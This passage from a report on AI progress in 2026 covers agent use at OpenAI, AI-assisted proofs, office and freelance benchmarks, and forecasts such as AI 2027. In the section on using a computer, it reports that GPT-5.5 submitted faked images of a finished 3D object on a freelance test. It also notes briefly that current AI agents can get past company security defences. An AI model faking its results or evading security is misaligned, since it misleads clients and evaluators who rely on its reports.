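Some evidence suggests that the mix of tasks changed. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks. They were also using agents far more, and the additional tasks may have been less suitable for agents. But OpenAI warned in November that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the improvement in its success rates. If staff had learned which tasks to avoid delegating, the AI would have improved more slowly than the published rates suggest. Testing each new model on the same sample of old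 requests would show how much the AI had improved.

The slow growth could also be real. Benchmarks with checkable answers resemble the problems companies train their models on, so scores could rise faster than performance on work that is hard to check. METR's November results give this explanation some support. They show that AI is weak at judgment, but they don't show how fast it is improving.

Naam therefore has a strong case that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of real tasks that AI can finish reliably. His case for slower growth is weaker, because it rests on one company's data over a few months, it depends heavily on the 80% threshold, and nobody held the tasks constant.

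### From activity to output

An agent that can't finish a task alone may still save someone hours, so a short in-house horizon doesn't mean AI is of little use. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another OpenAI survey, of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. Both surveys record opinions about usefulness rather than measurements of output, but people who found the agents too unreliable to be useful wouldn't give such answers.

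Changes in how people work also offer some evidence. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions.

The companies' clearest figures are on activity. Between May and October, agent work at OpenAI rose from half an eight-hour working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per calendar day. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used about $23,000 or more. Researchers also ran more experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that it had far more computing power than the year before.

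The effect on AI progress is harder to see. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year in Epoch AI's version since late 2024. TechRadar points out that the two use different benchmarks, so the difference of about 17% doesn't measure how much agents helped. Still, it is much smaller than the elevenfold rise in the time agents spend working. Some of the benefit may come later, since work done in October can't improve a model that finished training in August.

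People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, while models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. High-level planning was a very small share of the text agents produced between January and August. If choosing what to try limits research more than writing the code does, a large increase in coding will have only a modest effect on progress.

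## How AI compares with human experts, field by field

AI is ahead of the best people in some fields and well behind ordinary professionals in others. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A few months earlier, the best AI agent on a test of ordinary freelance projects had failed more than four fifths of them. GO-Science calls this uneven progress "jagged".

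### Software engineering

On self-contained programming tasks, AI does about as well as skilled professionals unless the task is very long. The latest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. A model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 91% of four-hour tasks if β = 1 in METR's curve. METR bases its task times only on successful human attempts, so horizons don't measure how often people fail the same tasks.

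Todd reports that AI scored 53% by the end of 2025 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest-style programming problems. These problems leave out much of a software engineer's job, such as finding out what a customer needs or changing old code without breaking it.

AI does worse inside a company. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI didn't publish how often its own engineers finish the same tasks, but their rate is probably higher.

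### Mathematics

FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, was the hardest standard test of AI's mathematical ability. Todd puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, so the test now does little to distinguish the leading models. Results on open problems are now more informative, and they compare AI with everyone who has tried to solve those problems and failed.

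Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the run of results from May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a somewhat famous geometry question. Larger claims followed in the autumn. The table gives the latest reported status of each.

| Claim | Announced | Checks so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down when an outside force acts (OpenAI) | 8 September | A computer accepted a formal proof | A written proof that matches the formal one |
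| 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results (OpenAI) | 6 October | About 42% of the main results have formal proofs | Outside review of most of the others |
| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI released the proofs for experts to study | Independent confirmation |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November | The written proof, and the other half of the prize problem |
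| A stronger Navier–Stokes result (Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | None outside the team when they announced it | Independent confirmation |
| The Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, working with Claude) | 20 November | Two specialist organisations certified the formal proof a day later | A proof that people can follow |

The formal proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can't confirm that the theorem at the top of the file is the famous problem. Reviewers have to compare the two and check that the author hasn't left a step unfinished or added an assumption.

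The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check of this kind. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative ran several independent proof checkers on an exported copy, so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. The checked proof covers only the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version on which many other results depend.

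Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, began with a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he proposed using a chain of transformations instead. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in that part of the argument. The proof is therefore joint work by a strong mathematician and an AI, although Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps.

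One person working without AI may also have solved the problem at about the same time. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown colleagues a 900-page draft proof months earlier, and mathematicians are still working through it.

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no one yet fully understands Alpöge's proof. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which may make it easier to understand. Until people understand the argument, they can't say whether it contains the kind of surprising connection between distant fields that Narayanan thinks AI is nowhere close to making. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by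 mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has a different weakness, because the proof that mathematicians read may not be the one that a computer checked. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives both a written proof and a formal one in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two.

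The written proof for the Yang–Mills problem runs to 1,147 pages and remains unpublished. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right question but did not claim to fully understand the written version. The proof builds on techniques from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says he knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, the "mass gap", and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off".

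The 722 manuscripts are better evidence of how often AI succeeds, because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it tried. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one solved problem, the model succeeded on at most about 9% of them.

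OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that also affected the other two. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but reviewing hundreds of papers takes much longer than a day, so more errors are likely. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries mainly about those without a Lean proof, some of which may contain serious errors.

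It is also unclear how hard the problems were. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspect that the model itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI, posed some of the more obscure questions. Mathematicians may never have tried to answer those questions, so solving them wouldn't show that AI is better than mathematicians. By contrast, many of the best mathematicians have attempted the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

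AI has therefore overtaken top mathematicians at finding proofs of precisely stated claims, at least with an expert's help or a large computing budget. It has not overtaken them at explaining the proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop", though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read were better at citing other people's work.

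### Open-ended research

Much of a scientist's work starts without a precise claim to prove. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

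The authors were demanding judges because they had worked on the same question and knew where it was easy to go wrong, but they may also have preferred their own approach. In a fairer comparison, reviewers would judge human and AI papers without knowing which was which. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. The finding still agrees with METR's November results on work that requires judgment.

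AI can do very well on scientific questions and still fail at research. GO-Science notes that AI systems outperform PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions. Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking and when the evidence is good enough, which such tests don't require.

### How GDPval tests office work

OpenAI created *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test AI on work that people are paid to do. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. In each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital.

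Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

Another expert in the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled responses to it. Each comparison takes over an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the AI's work as better than the human expert's or equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original 2025 test, 47.6% on a sample of 220 tasks. Newer models probably do better.

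An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score slightly above 50%, because ties count in its favour. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, it would score 55%. The judgements are also noisy, since two experts grading the same work agreed only 71% of the time. Graders may sometimes have recognised the AI's work by its style, although OpenAI removed the models' names from the files.

GDPval leaves out work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, conversations with other people, personal data or a company's own software. It also gives the AI everything it needs in one message. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context, the models did worse.

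### How the Remote Labor Index tests freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. They mostly bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, instead of asking professionals to write tasks. The freelancers supplied each project's brief, input files and final product, and reported how long the work had taken and what it had cost. After several rounds of review, 240 projects remained, with a median cost of $200 and an average of $633.

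The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to a client, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also left out back-end programming because evaluators can't easily inspect it in their web-based viewer. RLI therefore omits some of the software work at which AI is strongest.

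Trained human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They judge each project as a whole because a design can meet every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work meets this standard.

The best AI agent completed 2.5% of freelance jobs in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

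Better models explain only part of the rise. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that the newer agents worked in a loop with a critic, a separate agent that inspects the work and sends it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22.

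At these success rates, AI isn't clearly cheaper than a freelancer. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable one would cost about $930 at its 16.1% success rate, compared with an average human price of $633. It may have spent less, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the roughly one in six results that are acceptable.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but chance alone could produce a similar figure. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them, because both would fail nearly everything. The agreement rate becomes more informative as AI passes more projects. The study also didn't have a second freelancer attempt each project, so nobody knows whether a typical professional would score close to 100%.

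### Why the two tests give opposite impressions

GDPval and RLI appeared within weeks of each other. Taken alone, GDPval could suggest that AI had nearly caught up with office professionals, while RLI suggested that AI could replace almost none of them.

| | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote from experience | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio, web applications |
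| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What the judge knows | Which occupation the work is for, but not who did it | Which product is the human's |
| Question for the judge | Which piece of work is better? | Would a client accept the AI's as at least as good? |
| Best score in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The difference in length could in theory explain much of the gap. The average RLI project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task. If a project consisted of four separate GDPval tasks, and the AI had a 47.6% chance of matching the professional on each, it would match the professional on all four about 5% of the time (0.476⁴), not far above the actual 2.5%.

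But 新智元 reports that how long an RLI project takes people doesn't predict how hard it is for AI. This suggests that the kind of work is the main reason. Language models are best at text, and many RLI projects require an agent to operate design software and judge whether the result looks right. GDPval shows traces of the same weakness. GPT-5 made egregious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files, and still did in 64% after Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check the layout.

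The results may also depend on whether judges know which product is the AI's, because those who know may look harder for its faults. Having both informed and blind judges grade the same products would show how large this effect is.

Neither test covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. They also looked at APEX-Agents, a newer test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law. All three tests use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do a lawyer's or consultant's whole job.

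A larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI is improving gradually across many kinds of office work, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks. The study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding may not extend to the visual work in RLI.

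### Using a computer

AI also struggles with professional software when it judges the work of other AIs. The Center for AI Safety tested whether AI could replace its human evaluators on RLI. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of the finished object, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape.

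An AI judge that overrates GPT-5.5 nearly threefold would pass about 18% of the model's projects, when only 6.3% would be acceptable to a client. Even if it passed every acceptable project, about 65% of the projects it passed would be unacceptable. AI therefore can't yet reliably filter out its own failures in this kind of work the way Lean can in mathematics.

Agents do better at everyday tasks on the web. Mowshowitz reports that shopping through AI agents increased 80-fold in three months, from a tiny base, as the agents became good enough to help ordinary consumers. But this figure measures adoption, and most people can already shop online without expert help.

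### Persuasion and forecasting

Persuasion is one of the few fields outside mathematics in which AI has beaten leading human performers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for charity. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion in a survey. The result may not apply to negotiations that depend on years of trust.

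Forecasting is harder to test fairly. The questions must be about events that hadn't happened when the developer trained the model, and the organisers have to wait for the answers. They also need to give human forecasters the same questions at the same time, since someone who answers a month later has more information.

According to Mowshowitz, Colgate has replaced market research with AI-simulated consumers and claims 90% accuracy. This self-reported figure doesn't show how AI would compare with superforecasters, because predicting how shoppers will answer a survey is very different from predicting a war or an election.

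### Creative writing

Opinions about AI's prose are mostly unfavourable. Mowshowitz calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper tried to get several models to write detective fiction in the style of the 1920s and 1930s. Asking them to write brought out their usual mannerisms. They did better when she gave them the events leading up to a scene from an obscure novel and asked them to predict what came next, but she still found good prose very hard to get.

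Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, disagrees about one recent model, calling Google's Gemini Neon great at writing. All of these people knew they were reading AI. A better test would give readers complete stories by AI and by published novelists without saying who wrote them, much as GDPval does with office work. It would have to include long works, because a model that can imitate one scene may not be able to keep a plot and its characters consistent for 300 pages.

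### Medicine, laboratories and robots

GO-Science notes that AI can pass professional medical exams, which makes it comparable to a qualified doctor on written questions. Exam questions contain the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to get them from a patient who may forget a symptom or be embarrassed to mention it, and then decide which tests are worth doing. To compare AI with doctors properly, researchers would have to measure what happens to patients.

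Laboratory work also involves things the written protocol leaves out, such as a biologist noticing that a cell culture looks unhealthy or that a colleague's pipetting is careless. GDPval and RLI both exclude physical work, so their scores don't measure how well AI could run an experiment, with or without a robot.

The available comparison for robots is with ordinary people. Going by LeCun's point about the lack of household robots, AI is still worse than they are at general physical work. Robots can be faster and more precise than people at a single repeated task in a factory, but the rapid scenario requires far more than that.

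### Where AI leads and where it lags

The next table groups the fields by how AI compares with human experts, based on the best evidence above. Some fields appear in more than one group because the result depends on the kind of task.

| Position | Field | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above top experts on the test | Proving precisely stated mathematical claims | The Riemann hypothesis and other long-standing problems |
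| | Persuasion | Contests with debate champions and canvassers |
| About equal | Self-contained programming tasks of a few hours | METR's time horizons |
| | Self-contained office documents | 47.6% on GDPval in 2025 |
| Below | Technical work inside an AI company | 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks at OpenAI |
| | Open-ended research | Authors rejected both AI-produced papers |
| | Freelance design, video and 3D projects | At most 16.1% on RLI |
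| | Professional design software | AI judges missed serious faults in RLI projects |
| | General physical work | No robot that can work in any home |
| Not properly measured | Whole jobs in law, finance and consulting | Tests cover only self-contained tasks |
| | Forecasting | A company's claim about simulated consumers |
| | Creative writing | Opinions of readers who knew it was AI |
| | Medicine with real patients | Exam results |
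| | Laboratory work | Excluded from the main tests of paid work |

The tasks on which AI matches or beats human experts usually come with all the necessary information, and their results can be judged quickly. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the results, which also suits reinforcement learning. Persuasion has no correct answer for a computer to verify, but it can still produce a clear and immediate result, such as a donation. The tasks on which AI lags often require it to find out what people want, use tools built for human eyes and hands, or make choices whose quality only becomes clear much later.

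How useful a success rate is also depends on what happens when the AI fails. OpenAI's model produced publishable results on at most 9% of the problems it tried, but mathematicians still treated the release as historic, because OpenAI could leave out the failures and nobody was waiting for those answers. Fable 5 had a higher success rate on freelance projects, but a client who orders one building design needs it to be right, and for now has to pay a person to check it.

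## How the forecasts have fared

By late 2026, enough time had passed to score many predictions from 2024 and 2025. *AI 2027* is the easiest scenario to score because Kokotajlo and colleagues gave figures for particular months.

### Turning predictions into a pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, so progress was between a third and a half of the predicted speed. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland said the grade for valuation was 44%.

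Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. They averaged the results within each category and then combined the categories. This gave 58% to 66% depending on the method, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because they are less sure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute than how much compute there will be. That is a sensible reason, but the choice of average changed the result about as much as the next six months of events did.

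In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

| Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
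| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected training compute and the research workforce to grow more slowly. With that adjustment, a takeoff at 65% of the scenario's pace would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The conversion assumes that if the scenario was too fast about 2025, it is too fast about 2027 by the same proportion. That is a large assumption, because the scenario relies on ordinary progress in 2025 but on automated research in 2027.

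### The grades from February to August 2026

The February average covered very different results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% in mid-2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Central curve from the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
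| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |
| Uplift in AI software research | Steady rise from early 2025 | 17% of the predicted pace |

Scores on SWE-bench rose by only 2.5 points, compared with the predicted 13. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines an AI Digest survey whose respondents also overestimated progress on the benchmark. They expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%.

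Progress on the time horizon matched the model's central curve, but it was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the widely shared graph, which contained an error. Someone who saw only that graph in 2025 could fairly say that progress was about a third slower than forecast.

The argument on Second Thoughts was mainly about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up its own development. The blog's author considered uplift the most important part of the forecast, because the whole story depends on it, and thought 17% was a very poor score. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from their starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, they had published *AI 2027* before METR found that AI was slowing some developers down, and they later decided that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than they thought.

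Measured progress depends heavily on the starting point. As an invented example, suppose the forecasters expected uplift to rise from 1.2 to 1.5 and now think it rose from 1 to 1.25. Uplift has then risen 0.05 from the old starting point, or 17% of the expected 0.3, but 0.25 from the new one, or 83%. By their account, uplift grew at roughly the expected speed, but by the end of 2025 it had only reached the level they had originally assumed for April.

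Kokotajlo also pointed out that AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's projection since the grading. The blog's author agreed that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was extraordinary for such a young technology, but he thought it was very low if AI could really do everything its benchmark scores implied.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, because the project dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Removing a poor result such as the one for SWE-bench raises the average even if AI progress has not sped up. The improvement in revenue was real, though. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the scenario had the leading company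 earning $38 billion at that point.

The scenario's descriptions of 2025 and 2026 also had a mixed record. Computer-using assistants appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to find users, as predicted, while coding agents did well. The "Coding Automation" section, on early 2026, was fairly accurate. But according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the leading US company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the predicted three to nine. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened by August 2026, although its best models were about seven months behind, close to the predicted six. The AI Futures Project also doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the level of security it expected, because current AI agents can get past their defences. The project's biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had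 not risen at all in the survey it had chosen as a measure.

### Behind on progress, ahead on acceleration

In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is compatible with the August grade, which covers how far AI and its industry have come since April 2025. The November figure covers how much AI is now speeding up further progress, and that speedup can be ahead of the scenario even when overall progress is behind it.

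Lifland and colleagues used METR's study of Anthropic to estimate the current speed-up at 1.7. The scenario reaches that level five months later, around April 2027. By this measure, actual progress would be about 1.25 times as fast as the scenario's, because it took 19 months to reach a level that takes 24 months in the scenario.

The lead is much less certain than the August grade. It depends on one company's progress and on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. In August, research uplift was the weakest of the main measures, but three months later a closely related quantity was ahead of schedule. AI's contribution may have grown that quickly, but the two estimates came from different methods, and the later one covers overall progress instead of software research alone, so part of the jump could be a difference in measurement.

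### How the forecast dates moved

The AI Futures Project changed its dates several times between *AI 2027* and the end of 2026. AGI in this table means TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
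| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication, mainly because his colleagues argued that AI would still have gaps to close after mastering the benchmarks.

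The next delay followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gave his reasons in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might produce a sudden jump by then, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours, but this did not happen. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, still faster than the 185 days of 2024.

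According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 after correcting the timelines model and seeing METR's evidence that AI could slow developers down, then to 2035 because of early results from the project's new model. The delays of 2025 therefore came from better modelling, lower estimates of uplift and the lack of a jump, not from a slowdown in AI progress.

Critics nevertheless treated the later dates as a retreat. Marcus took them as a sign that the United States had built its national AI policy on a fantasy. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project complained that this and other articles had presented the new model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although that output was based on Lifland's inputs. Malcolm Murray, an expert on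 managing AI risks, told the Guardian that many people had moved their dates back as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were and how slowly the real world changes. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relayed his comments in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu*.

Marcus was right that the scenario's best-known author had moved away from 2027. But several of the author's reasons for the change concerned errors in a model, and these gave little support to Marcus's claim that AGI would not arrive this decade.

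The forecasts changed direction in April 2026, after METR's new tasks and results from three new models led Kokotajlo and colleagues to shorten their estimate of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did. In August, Kokotajlo moved his date to one month before his model's because events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace. METR's report on Anthropic then prompted the November forecast, which gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

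Mowshowitz thinks much of this change should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

If forecasters fully account for each piece of evidence as it arrives, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. Kokotajlo's main revisions since the start of 2025 were three to later dates, followed by three to earlier ones. Six coin tosses would switch between heads and tails no more than once about 19% of the time. This is slight evidence that he adjusts too slowly, but six revisions are too few to establish it.

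### LEAP's panel and Todd

Todd scored several groups of forecasters in October 2026 and concluded that almost all of them had expected slower progress than occurred. This table combines his figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's results from the LEAP survey.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
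| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%; experts, superforecasters and the public lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Public 3 hours, experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists with, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

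Todd's clearest miss was on FrontierMath. He expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, but it came within three points of that more than three years early. His figure of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is less certain because reported scores on that benchmark differ, but even half that score would have beaten his forecast a year early.

Todd is slightly unfair to LEAP on time horizons. He writes that most people expected three hours and that AI got there in April, when the model in question came out, but only the public's median was that low. The forecasts were for the end of December, however, and at a doubling time of four months, three more weeks of progress would have matched even the superforecasters' 3.5 hours.

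The panel's longer-range answers look much too cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. To get from the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the horizon would need to double only about once every three years. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps few experts held both views. But the horizon had recently been doubling every four months, and at that pace it would have reached eight hours before the end of 2026.

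These answers also complicate Todd's ranking, which puts superforecasters and the public furthest from the truth and experts closer to it. The superforecasters expected faster progress on time horizons than the experts did.

Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges or on course to be, and the other two, on mathematics and programming, were far too low. He gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a forecast that adds only another two points will be far too low.

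Forecasters in this period erred in both directions. A METR researcher who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence made 2025 predictions that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated benchmark results, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

The researcher then made more cautious forecasts of AI capability, which progress soon exceeded. In January 2026 the researcher predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March thought this was clearly too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed by the summer,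 although Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes that result as more ambiguous than it first seemed.

### Researchers, company leaders and sceptics

AI researchers made the largest error on record here. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude both came within two years of the survey. Unless mathematicians reject both, the median estimate was more than 25 years too late. Todd did little better, giving such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

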